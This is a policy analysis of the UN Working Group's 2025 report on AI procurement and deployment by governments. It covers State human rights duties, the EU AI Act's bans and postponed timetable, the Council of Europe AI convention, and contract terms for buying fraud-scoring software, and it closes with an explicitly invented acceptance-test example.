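# Governments as regulators, buyers and users of AI: the State duty to protect in the 2025 report of the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights

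## The report and the duties it places on governments

The 31 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out how States and companies should prevent business from harming people's rights, and how victims should get redress. John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on the subject, proposed them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit organisation. In the same resolution, the Council set up the Working Group, a panel of five independent experts who promote the principles and help States and companies apply them.

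The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (June 2025), UN document A/HRC/59/53, explains how the Guiding Principles apply when governments and companies acquire and use AI systems. It covers governments as regulators of everyone's AI, as buyers of AI from suppliers, and as users of those purchased systems on their own populations. The report ends with fifteen recommendations to States and twelve to businesses.

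### Who wrote it, and Yeophantong's part

The report is dated 14 May 2025. Lyra Jakulevičienė, a law professor at Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania who then chaired the Working Group, presented it to the Council on 19 June. "States must act as responsible regulators, procurers, and deployers of AI," she said in *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, a UN press release on ReliefWeb. She was also the only speaker on the programme when the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2024) held a public consultation on the planned report. She may therefore have led the work, though only the Working Group's name appears on the report.

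Pichamon Yeophantong, a political scientist at Deakin University in Australia according to the OECD's *Pichamon Yeophantong* speaker page, was one of the five experts. She has chaired the Working Group at least twice, but was not chair when the report came out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Working Group* page lists her as vice-chair from 1 July 2022, and AICHR (2025), the human rights commission of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, records her as chair at an event in 2023. A later version of the Resource Centre's page lists Robert McCorquodale as chair and Yeophantong as an ordinary member by January 2024. She was chair again by 24 October 2025, the date of the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *UN experts call on businesses to take stronger action* (2025), a press release on a report about migrant workers that she presented to the General Assembly, so she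 must have returned to the role in the four months after Jakulevičienė's presentation. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) calendar lists her among the Working Group's speakers for 23 June 2026.

A web search found no public statement by Yeophantong on AI and governments' duties under the Guiding Principles. The closest is her 2023 talk on human rights due diligence, the continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for harm to human rights. According to AICHR's summary, she discussed a corporate due diligence law that the European Union was then negotiating and its likely effect on supply chains in Asia and the Pacific. The positions in the AI report are the Working Group's and can be attributed to her only as one of its five members.

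### What the Guiding Principles require of a State

The Guiding Principles have three pillars: the State's duty to protect human rights, the responsibility of companies to respect them, and access to remedy for victims. The first ten principles cover the State's duty, and six of them are directly relevant to AI.

- Principle 1 is the foundation. States must protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, companies included, and that means taking steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it.
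- Under Principle 3, States should enforce the laws that make companies respect human rights, look for gaps in them, and give companies guidance. The commentary adds that they should consider a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures.
- Principle 4 concerns companies that the State owns, controls or heavily supports, for example with export credit. Here it should take additional steps, which can include making due diligence compulsory.
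- Principle 5 is about public services in private hands. A State that contracts a service out should exercise adequate oversight of the company, and the commentary makes clear that it keeps its own human rights obligations when it does so.
- Principle 6 is about purchasing: States should promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with.
- Under Principle 8, every department and agency that shapes business practice should know the State's human rights obligations and observe them, with the information, training and support this takes.

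None of this is binding law. The Council's endorsement was a political act, quite unlike the ratification of a treaty, and the Guiding Principles themselves include a proviso that they create no new obligations in international law. The same proviso preserves whatever obligations a State already has, and those come mostly from treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges every State that has ratified it both to respect the rights it lists and to ensure them, privacy and equality before the law among them. Its sister covenant on economic, social and cultural rights covers social security. (This is also why the verb in Principle 1 is "must" and in the other five "should": treaty law already contained the duty to protect.)

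A ministry that gives its purchasing staff no human rights training falls short of Guiding Principle 8, but that alone does not breach a treaty. Using facial recognition to track down people who took part in a peaceful march does violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights if the State is a party, regardless of the Guiding Principles. The Working Group's fifteen recommendations carry even less legal weight than the Principles, because they are expert advice on how to apply non-binding principles. A recommendation is compulsory only where a treaty or national statute requires the same action.

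### When the State itself does the harm

Paragraph 20 of the report distinguishes two duties, and most of the rest of the report depends on this distinction. A State must protect human rights from harm by others when it regulates AI, and it must respect those rights in its own conduct when it buys AI systems and uses them to provide public services.

Suppose a welfare office buys software that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud. The software flags a woman who has done nothing wrong, and the office stops her payments. Because the office made the decision, the State itself has violated her right to social security. It cannot excuse this by saying that a supplier provided the software or that the country has an excellent AI law. She can ask for her money back and for a decision the office can justify. Better supervision of the software industry would be welcome, but it would not resolve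 her complaint. If a private lender had treated her this way, the lender would have done the harm, and the question for the State would be whether its laws and regulators had done enough to prevent it.

The Working Group gives this distinction half a sentence. Paragraph 5, which introduces the Guiding Principles, mentions only the duty to protect people from third parties, so a reader who skipped paragraph 20 could conclude that only companies can do wrong. The recommendations partly make up for this. One asks States to shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to "businesses and public authorities", which makes sense only if public authorities can cause such harm.

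The report's treatment of purchasing has a similar gap. In paragraph 28 the Working Group relies on the commentary to Principle 6, which says government contracts give States "unique opportunities" to promote respect for human rights among suppliers. This argument rests on the State's leverage as a large customer. For many AI contracts, Principle 5 would have been a stronger basis. A supplier that runs a welfare office's fraud scoring month after month is delivering part of a public service, so the State should oversee it adequately and remains answerable for the result.

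The Working Group never cites Principle 5. It cites only Principles 6, 14 and 22 by number, and the last two are about companies. It comes close to Principle 5 when it connects the small number of AI developers, and the difficulty of leaving a supplier once a system is in place, with harm from the privatisation of public services. It also touches on the subjects of Principles 4 and 8 without citing them, saying that State-owned enterprises should lead by example and that public bodies need coherent policies and trained staff. Leaving out Principle 5 does not change what a State owes the claimant, because that obligation comes from the treaties. But it leaves an official with a weaker argument than the report could have provided, for example when a finance department asks why the contract needs to pay for oversight.

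### What the report covers and what it rests on

The Working Group considered only AI that States and companies acquire from others. It defines procurement as the process of acquiring or obtaining an AI system, and deployment as making the system operational in the real world. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It focuses mainly on "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks or domains. This limit matters to any office buying a general-purpose assistant.

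The report covers a ministry that buys a fraud-scoring tool but, according to the notice for the 2024 consultation, not one whose own programmers write the same tool. This distinction is odd, because the claimant has the same rights against both ministries. The Working Group itself acknowledges that the duty to protect applies at every stage of an AI system's life.

Within these limits, the report is broad. Sanchez-Graells (2025), in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, observes that it covers private as well as public procurement. Sanchez-Graells is a procurement scholar whose work the Working Group cites in three footnotes. One result of this breadth is that the report has only four paragraphs on States as buyers.

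The Working Group drew its evidence from written submissions by "over 75" contributors (States, businesses, civil society organisations and academics), interviews with experts, and open, regional and targeted consultations. The footnotes refer to submissions from only five governments (Brazil, Estonia, Germany, Lithuania and South Korea), and the text does not name the experts or give the number of interviews. Submissions were voluntary, so most contributors presumably had a good practice to show or a bad one to complain about.

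Material of this kind can show that a practice exists somewhere, or that some country has put a safeguard in place, but it is much weaker evidence of how common something is. The Working Group itself calls its list of examples non-exhaustive. It also writes that States have low awareness of their own use of AI, and that AI procurement and deployment often lack transparency. Both claims are plausible, but the report gives no count for either, so readers have to take them as the considered impression of five experts who talked to many people.

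### The objections of China and India

The evidence for two sentences in paragraph 33, which deals with harm from AI in public services, was attacked in the Council. In the first, the Working Group says it has received reports that China is deploying facial recognition, including to "identify dissenters and ethnic minorities". In the second, it says it has received other reports that AI has been used in India and the Philippines to identify human rights defenders, including Indigenous defenders.

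The paragraph gives no source for either claim. The footnote after the passage on China belongs to the next sentence, which is about a March 2025 regulation in which China's cyberspace regulator stated that nobody should be forced to verify their identity by facial recognition. There is no footnote for India and the Philippines. In the same paragraph, the Working Group footnotes its claims about gender bias in transport systems and about a Nigerian cash-transfer scheme, so house style alone does not explain the omission.

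GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025), a rough summary of the debate by a Geneva human rights organisation, records China as opposing the comments on facial recognition. According to the summary, China called the technology a common means of improving social governance and public safety, and pointed to its rules on how the technology may be used. The summary needs to be read with some care because it describes Cambodia as opposing the report in the middle of an otherwise supportive passage. It also describes Jakulevičienė as asking to shift the burden of proof to AI providers, without mentioning the public authorities included in the published recommendation.

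If that summary is fair, China defended facial recognition in general but did not answer the specific allegation. Nothing in the summary addresses dissenters or ethnic minorities. The March 2025 rule does little to answer the allegation either, because it bans forced identity checks, and a camera can pick a face out of a crowd without asking anyone to verify their identity.

The Permanent Mission of India published its remarks as *Statement by India during the Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group* (2025). Gaurav Kumar Thakur, a counsellor at the mission, complained of "an unverified claim" that AI singles out human rights defenders in India, rejected "unfounded insinuations", and asked for evidence-based analysis in future. According to the statement, the Working Group attributed the claim to a "source", but the published paragraph cites only reports the Working Group has received.

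India is right about the sourcing. UN experts may keep an informant's name confidential where disclosure could put someone in danger, as it could for people who report on the surveillance of activists. But that hardly explains why the paragraph gives no year, agency or description of the system, and nobody can check the allegation without those details. India has not shown, however, that the allegation is "unfounded". It argues that its constitution and data protection law provide safeguards and let people go to court. A human rights defender might use those protections after the event, but they don't establish whether any agency has used AI in this way.

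The Working Group's footnotes on remedy cite a case that would have supported the general point better, because its facts are on the public record and a court has ruled on them. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2023 that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom the Moscow police had traced with facial recognition.

Both governments objected to the report's statements about them, but India expressly agreed that AI practice should incorporate the Guiding Principles. The Nordic-Baltic States' *Item 3* (2025), a joint statement by eight countries, welcomed the focus on AI, and according to GCHRAGD, Switzerland praised the call to prohibit certain uses outright. An official can reasonably treat the two disputed sentences as allegations that still need investigating and use the recommendations anyway. Even the recommendation for specific measures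 to protect human rights defenders has separate support in Human Rights Council resolution 58/23, which called on States to stop the misuse of digital tools against defenders.

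## Making the rules: binding law, voluntary guidance and bans

Many laws that never mention AI still apply to it, as the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights points out. A welfare office that uses AI to score benefit claims for fraud, for example, already has to obey data protection law, equality law and the statute that governs when it may stop a payment. The Working Group recommends that States bring their privacy and data protection laws up to international human rights standards, and suggests that they consult on how far existing data and consumer law covers AI. Officials also need to know which AI systems their colleagues are using. According to GCHRAGD, Jakulevičienė told the Council that even a country with no AI industry can map the AI already in use.

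### How far existing law goes

Portugal amended its Labour Code in 2023 to extend its equal treatment rules to employers' decisions that rely on algorithms. In *SCHUFA Holding*, a December 2023 case that the Working Group cites in a footnote, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied general data protection law, rather than an AI statute, to a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision, which the law restricts, if the lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a fraud score that a welfare office follows more or less automatically.

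But when the welfare office gets its system from a supplier, data protection law puts duties mainly on the office, which decides how to use the personal data, and much less on the company that wrote the software. The office may therefore owe a claimant an explanation that only the supplier can give. This is probably the best argument for a separate AI law, which can put duties on the supplier directly.

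### What the smart mix asks for

The "smart mix" of measures in Guiding Principle 3 leaves open how much of the rest should be law. For AI, the mix might combine a statute that makes suppliers document their systems, a treaty, international guidelines for companies and training for officials. The principle's commentary, which the non-profit organisation Shift reproduces in *Pillar 1*, warns States not to assume that businesses always prefer, or benefit from, State inaction.

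Ruggie complained that people misuse the phrase "smart mix" to mean voluntary measures alone, in remarks that the law professor Backer (2024) quotes in *The United Nations Guiding Principles for Business and Human Rights*. He answered that Principle 1 already calls for effective legislation. Backer reads Principle 3 itself as setting no hierarchy among the measures and no preference for any of them. The two views can both be right, because a State may choose its own mix but the mix has to protect people. According to the Working Group's *Guidance on National Action Plans on Business and Human Rights* (2017), choosing a smart mix also implies that governments respect their legal obligations. A government that relies on voluntary codes alone would have to show that the codes protect people.

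The Working Group doesn't use the phrase "smart mix" in its paragraphs on regulators or in its recommendations to States, which is a little surprising because it consulted on the AI report at its November 2024 Forum, where the smart mix was the theme. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Thirteenth session of the Forum on Business and Human Rights* (2025) records the chair as saying that mandatory human rights due diligence should be a key regulatory tool. A vice-president of the clothing company Cotopaxi, which finds abuses in its supply chain every year despite its own due diligence, also asked for mandatory measures to complement the voluntary ones. One company is little evidence about business in general, but Cotopaxi is the kind of company the commentary describes.

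The Working Group favours law over guidance. It wants States to have robust legal frameworks, require due diligence and documentation, mandate public registration and prohibit some systems. Guidance and training take up only a small part of its fifteen recommendations. This emphasis makes sense for AI because the Working Group already counts more than 1,000 AI-related standards and more than 50 governance initiatives built on ethics, responsibility or safety, so another set of principles would change very little.

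The report prefers binding law but gives few strong examples of it. Paragraph 23 cites five examples of "legally binding standards", but only South Korea's AI Framework Act is a general statute. California's example is an executive order on the state's own purchasing, Chile's is a procurement policy, Lithuania's is a resolution on principles, and Rwanda's is a plan to write guidelines. In paragraph 27, the example of a right to choose a human instead of an AI system comes from a bill in the Philippines. The report therefore offers officials few tested models, and it doesn't rank the duties it wants States to impose. Documentation is a sensible place to start, because auditors and courts can do little with a system if its data and limits are not recorded.

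### The OECD guidance and its critics

In February 2026, after the report came out, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. This is the obvious candidate for the voluntary part of the mix. The OECD says that all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. It covers companies that supply inputs such as data, computing power or capital, companies that develop and run AI systems, and companies in any sector that use them (OECD, 2026).

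It asks them to take six steps: write responsible conduct into their policies and management, identify actual and possible harm, stop or reduce it, track the results, communicate what they did, and help put right the harm they caused or contributed to. A software supplier might discover at the second step that its fraud model flags single mothers too often. It would then correct or withdraw the model, check whether the error rate fell, tell its customers what it did, and help compensate the women affected.

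Companies do not have to follow this guidance unless a law requires them to. However, governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies run national contact points, where anyone may bring a complaint about a company's conduct. The contact point offers mediation and must publish a final statement, but it cannot order compensation.

Linis-Dinco (2026), in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, rejects the OECD's whole approach on behalf of the Manushya Foundation, which works with human rights defenders in Southeast Asia. The statement argues that the language of risk turns violations into probabilities for a company to manage, and that voluntary guardrails will never protect anyone. It also attacks the OECD's advice that companies "consider" not entering, or withdrawing from, countries whose laws conflict with human rights.

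Some of this criticism is mistaken. Linis-Dinco complains that data labellers in countries like the Philippines go unmentioned, but the OECD lists data annotation services and digital labour platforms among the businesses that should carry out due diligence. The OECD also covers harm that has already happened, and it tells companies to responsibly stop deploying a system while severe harm is occurring. The objection to the word "consider" is much harder to answer, because a company that sells surveillance software to a repressive government can consider withdrawing, decide to stay and still claim to have followed the advice. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the civil society network OECD Watch, is less critical and calls the guidance a useful resource, though one that leaves out many risks. Legislators could make due diligence compulsory and refer companies to the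 guidance for how to do it.

### The EU AI Act and its new timetable

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed binding law that the Working Group discusses. The Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for:

- Article 5 bans a short list of practices.
- High-risk systems are lawful only if their suppliers and users meet set duties. This tier covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, policing, migration and access to public benefits.
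- Chatbots and tools that generate deepfakes carry duties of transparency, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content.
- Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties.

Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which many of these systems run.

Software that helps a welfare office decide whether to reduce or stop a benefit belongs in the high-risk tier. Its supplier must manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The office must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and, as a public body, assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use.

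None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Duties for the listed sensitive uses, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The Working Group wrote in 2025 that some public and private bodies must assess the impact on fundamental rights, but that duty does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a claimant whose payments stop has to rely on the older laws.

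Most of the bans took effect sooner, on 2 February 2025. The Omnibus added a ban covering "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That ban took effect this month, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

### Red lines

In paragraph 64, the Working Group asks the international community to agree on red lines, meaning uses of AI that no safeguard can make acceptable, and names four. The EU has banned practices similar to three of them, with exceptions, but has no general ban on the remaining one, mass surveillance.

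| Red line in paragraph 64 | Nearest ban in Article 5 of the AI Act | What Article 5 still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Remote real-time facial recognition | Police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places | Searches for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, responses to terrorist or imminent threats to life, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes, if national law permits and, except in urgent cases, a court or independent authority approves first |
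| Mass surveillance | No ban under that name; the Act bans untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build databases, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions | Most other large-scale monitoring, including facial recognition on recorded footage |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and forecasts about places |
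| Social scoring | Scoring people over time on behaviour or personal traits, if this leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | Scoring for a specific, lawful purpose, such as creditworthiness |

The Working Group's list would be hard to enact as it stands, because it defines none of the four terms. It is unclear, for example, whether a map of likely burglaries would count as predictive policing. The term "real-time" also excludes identification from existing images. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the Moscow police identified the protester from images posted online, then used live cameras to find him in the metro, so a ban on real-time recognition would have stopped the arrest in the metro but not the identification.

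The report seems to contradict itself about bans. In paragraph 13 the Working Group writes that the AI Act bans certain systems, but in paragraph 16 it writes that current legislation "does not set absolute limits". Taken literally, the second statement is wrong, because the Act's ban on scraping images of faces to build databases has no exception for police or anyone else within the Act's scope. One of the two works cited in the supporting footnote, by Francesco Lapenta, has a web address dating from November 2021, long before the EU adopted the Act.

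The example in paragraph 16 suggests a narrower point that is correct. The Working Group says there are no clearly defined red lines, even after a fundamental rights impact assessment. An office that finds serious dangers when it assesses a high-risk system has to describe them and plan for them, but the Act sets no level of danger at which the office must give up the system. Jakulevičienė put the wider complaint better in the Council, where, according to GCHRAGD, she referred to the lack of "universal standards" with clear red lines. That wording allows for the EU's bans, which have no worldwide equivalent.

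### Exports and exceptions

The Working Group complains that the AI Act lets companies export systems that are banned in the EU, and the Act's text supports this criticism. Article 5 prohibits placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but the Act's definitions of the first two cover only the EU. A company in Lyon may therefore build a social scoring system and sell it to a ministry outside the EU, provided that nobody uses the output in the EU. The Act restricts real-time facial recognition even less, because it bans only police use and not sale.

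Export control law helps a little. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, a company needs a licence to export covert surveillance technology if the authorities have warned that the buyer may use it for internal repression. Social scoring software would often fall outside that rule.

The Working Group identifies the problem but offers no remedy for it. It recommends that States prohibit the "deployment" of systems that cannot comply with human rights standards, but a State could do that at home while its companies kept selling the same systems abroad. Legislators who want to address this should also ban the sale and export of these systems.

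The complaint about broad exceptions is also valid. The Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. Police have the exceptions in the table, and police and migration authorities may keep their entries in the Act's database out of public view. Some exceptions, such as searching for a kidnapped child, are easy to defend, but the national security exclusion is harder to justify because governments that want to watch their critics often call them a security threat.

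### The Council of Europe convention

A treaty could spread common limits beyond the EU. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 States that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. States that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people somewhere to complain, and keep records that let them challenge decisions. The convention lets each country decide whether to ban particular uses of AI.

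The Working Group calls the Council of Europe's AI convention the first legally binding international instrument in the field, but it does not bind anyone yet. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member States, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. Even if four more parties had ratified it the next day, it could not enter into force before February 2027.

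The Working Group also objects that each State decides how far the convention's measures apply to private companies, "if at all". This is slightly unfair, because a State must address the risks from private companies whether it applies the convention's own rules to them or takes other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the convention's rules, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act. Much of people's protection under the convention against companies in Europe therefore now depends on the Act's postponed timetable.

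The criticism is sound on national security. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

### Who supervises

The Working Group recommends independent oversight of AI systems and a duty to clearly document their capabilities, limits and data. It says its consultations revealed an urgent need for independent bodies that can audit both public and private users of AI. A New York City law, for example, already requires independent bias audits of AI systems used in employment decisions.

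The Working Group also describes how governments coordinate AI policy, which is separate from independent oversight. Japan spreads the work across ministries through an AI Strategy Team, while Germany planned to make its Interior Ministry and an advisory centre the main coordinators for AI in public administration. These arrangements can keep departments from contradicting each other, but they don't give a claimant an independent body to turn to, and an interior ministry is poorly placed to judge a police force's facial recognition. A data protection authority is often a better choice, if it gets the money and technical staff, because it already has legal independence and powers to investigate. The AI Act requires the supervisor of high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice to be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence.

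The Working Group is too pessimistic about complaints under the EU AI Act. In paragraph 57 it describes complaints to the European AI Office and regrets that public interest organisations cannot lodge any. Article 85 lets any natural or legal person, including an incorporated charity, complain to the national market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The Working Group's concern about weak enforcement is more realistic, since a right to complain is of little use if the authority has no staff to review complaints.

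### Should companies have direct duties?

The Sikh Human Rights Group, a non-governmental organisation, raised a more basic objection in the Council. According to GCHRAGD, the group argued that the report relies mainly on State regulation and introduces no binding obligations for companies, which lets transnational corporations violate rights with impunity. The group wants these corporations to be directly responsible.

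The Working Group could reply that a State can already choose to impose duties on companies directly through national law. Under the AI Act, for example, a company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the same debate, Jakulevičienė called for mandatory due diligence across a company's entire value chain and for attention to liability. Human rights treaties bind States and generally not companies, and a panel whose job is to promote the Guiding Principles cannot change that. Colombia, Chile, Cuba and Malawi supported a binding treaty on business and human rights, but the drafts so far also work by obliging States to regulate companies.

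That reply fails where the State does not want to regulate. A government that buys facial recognition to find its opponents will not punish the supplier for selling it. The supplier's home State could punish it, because international law generally allows States to regulate what their companies do abroad, but the commentary to Guiding Principle 2 says that States are not generally required to do so. An export ban in the supplier's country would probably protect the people under surveillance more than a new international duty on the company, which a court would still have to enforce.

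## Buying AI: what to require in tenders and contracts

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so for the next year a public buyer in Europe may get more from a supplier through a contract than through the Act. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights calls public procurement "a key junction" for preventing harm. It recommends that States carry out human rights due diligence on AI and require it of others, give purchasing staff specific guidance, train the people involved, and demand clear documentation of a system's capabilities, limits and data sources. It does not set out what a tender or contract should contain, so a welfare office that wants software to score benefit claims for fraud has to work out most of the terms itself or borrow them.

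### Deciding whether to buy

Under Chile's guidelines, public bodies should first check whether AI is the best technology for the problem, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025). Romina Garrido, who coordinated the project behind Chile's AI purchasing rules at GobLab, a university innovation lab, advises buyers to describe the problem and leave the solution open. The welfare office's problem might be that it overpays people. If a confusing form causes most of the overpayments, a clearer form would help more than a fraud model.

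Chile's purchasing directive also recommends mapping the available data and its quality. This matters a lot for fraud scoring. If inspectors mostly visited poor neighbourhoods in the past, most known fraud cases will come from those neighbourhoods, and a model trained on them will reflect where inspectors went.

The human rights impact assessment should start at this stage too, because the office needs its findings to decide what to demand from bidders. Before inviting bids, the office can write down the system's purpose, which groups it could harm, what error rates the office would tolerate, and what would make it abandon the purchase. The Working Group wants public disclosure to be a requirement during procurement. Publishing these few pages with the tender would be an easy way to provide that disclosure, and would give claimants' organisations time to object.

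### What to ask of bidders

The report's most specific purchasing conditions are for companies. In paragraph 66(h), the Working Group recommends that businesses issuing tenders require bidders to follow international human rights standards, conduct thorough human rights due diligence and report openly on potential harm. In paragraph 46, it suggests asking for a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components) or for documentation that helps explain the system's output. It adds that transparency about algorithms should take precedence over trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high. None of the recommendations to States is as specific. The closest is paragraph 65(e), which covers requiring due diligence and using procurement to "drive compliance".

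Most of these conditions should also work for States, which have a stronger reason than companies to impose them. A welfare office has to justify its decision to the woman whose payments it stopped, and it can't do that if the supplier keeps the fraud-scoring method secret. But public buyers have less freedom than companies in choosing suppliers. Under EU procurement law, conditions must relate to the subject of the contract, which excludes a bidder's general corporate policy. The office could therefore require due diligence on the scoring system, probably including the treatment of the workers who labelled its training data, but it would struggle to justify requiring a human rights policy for the bidder's whole business.

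Disclosure terms also belong in the tender because a supplier who first hears of them after signing can refuse. If bidders know from the start that auditors and claimants will see how the system produces its scores, they can raise their price or decide not to bid.

Khan (2025), in *Aligning AI Procurement with Human Rights*, reads the report as telling governments to put enforceable obligations into procurement contracts, and lists audit rights among the terms they should include. The advice is good, but Khan reads the report generously. In its paragraphs on States as buyers, the Working Group mentions contract terms only when describing what the EU and Chile have done.

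### Chile's tender terms

Chile's standard tender terms, which the Working Group presents as a current example, had lapsed well before its report came out. ChileCompra, the national purchasing agency, introduced them in December 2022, made them mandatory for about a year, and revoked them in December 2023 because of a new procurement law (Kaye, 2024, *When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples with...*, World Privacy Forum). The directive that ChileCompra published that same month only makes recommendations, as does its March 2026 replacement, according to the OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026).

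The old terms are still worth copying. They applied to systems for tasks such as user profiling, fraud detection and prediction, according to the OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos de ciencia*. Suppliers had to report statistical equity metrics, analyse their data and models for bias, and propose additional data protection measures. Public bodies also evaluated the models for accuracy, transparency and ways of explaining their output, and suppliers had to record the results in their deliverables.

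An equity metric compares how a model treats different groups. Kaye names two that Chile's social security agency, SUSESO, used on its models. Statistical parity difference subtracts one group's rate of a given outcome from another's, and the disparate impact ratio divides one rate by the other.

SUSESO is a good test of the terms because its decisions resemble those of the welfare office. Around 80 staff handled about 200,000 claims in a year, many of them appeals over sick pay from people on low incomes. In 2023, the agency used the terms to hire suppliers for a model to speed up sick leave claims and for an audit of an existing model for mental health claims. GobLab helped evaluate both models and joined the weekly meetings on the sick leave model.

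Rodrigo Moya, who managed the projects, told Kaye that the template gave more weight to price and competition than to the responsible AI criteria. A bidder with a poor record on bias could presumably make up the lost points by charging less. The welfare office can avoid this by rejecting any bid that doesn't meet its equity requirement before comparing prices.

### The EU model clauses

Once the office has chosen a supplier, it can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to its contract. An expert community supported by the Commission shared a version of the clauses in April 2023 and published an update that September. Their use is voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position. The clauses most relevant to fraud scoring are these:

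| Article | What the supplier must do | What the office still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2: risk management and testing | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and test the system before delivery against thresholds set in advance | The thresholds, and what happens if it disagrees with the supplier, who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 3: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and reduce bias | Which local groups the data must represent |
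| 4 and Annex C: documentation | Hand over technical documents, including accuracy for specific groups | Who will read them |
| 7: human oversight | Design the system so that staff can understand, override and stop it | Enough trained staff with time to do so |
| 8 and Annex G: accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy | The level, because Annex G is blank |
| 13: corrective action | Correct any breach of the clauses immediately and inform the office | A standard precise enough for the system to fail |
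| 14: explanation (optional) | Help explain decisions to the people affected, with information that can include source code | Whether to include the article at all |
| 20: audit | Cooperate with an audit once a year or after a substantial modification | A budget for the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, for the supplier's costs |

Article 14 comes closest to the Working Group's advice on trade secrets. It is optional, but it lets the office share technical information with a claimant as far as she needs it, so an office that buys fraud scoring should treat it as compulsory. The office should do the same with Article 12, another optional article, under which the supplier helps with its fundamental rights assessment.

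The EU model clauses treat a system as delivered when the supplier informs the office that it meets the agreed conditions and is ready for use. An office that wants to test the system itself and refuse it if it fails therefore needs an acceptance clause in the main contract. The official commentary offers little help in writing one. Sanchez-Graells (2025), in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that it barely explains how the clauses fit with the rest of the contract, and calls the March 2025 update "really minor".

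A light version covers systems that are not high-risk, such as a chatbot that answers general questions about benefits. Sanchez-Graells points out that this version has no default terms on corrective action, registration or audit, so a buyer who starts from it may never learn that such terms exist.

The United States instead issues orders to its agencies. In memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Contracts for high-impact uses must also follow separate federal rules on testing, impact assessment and human oversight. Agencies have less freedom to ignore these rules than a European office has to ignore the model clauses, but many of the rules protect the government as a customer, and they don't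 cover national security systems. Memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025 added contract terms on truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" for large language models, which would not help a claimant whom a fraud model had wrongly flagged.

### An invented acceptance test

Suppose the welfare office tests the tool on 10,000 claimants before paying for it. The numbers here are invented. The tool catches 70% of the 2% of claimants who commit fraud, and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent ones. Group A, perhaps people born abroad, makes up a fifth of the claimants and has the same fraud rate as everyone else. But the tool wrongly flags 20% of innocent claimants in Group A, compared with 7.5% of the rest. The table assumes that the tool catches 70% of fraud in both groups.

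| | Group A | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| People committing fraud | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Innocent people flagged | 392 | 588 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6.7% | 16% | 12.5% |

Seven out of eight flags are wrong, mainly because innocent claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1. Group A makes up 20% of claimants but 40% of the innocent people flagged.

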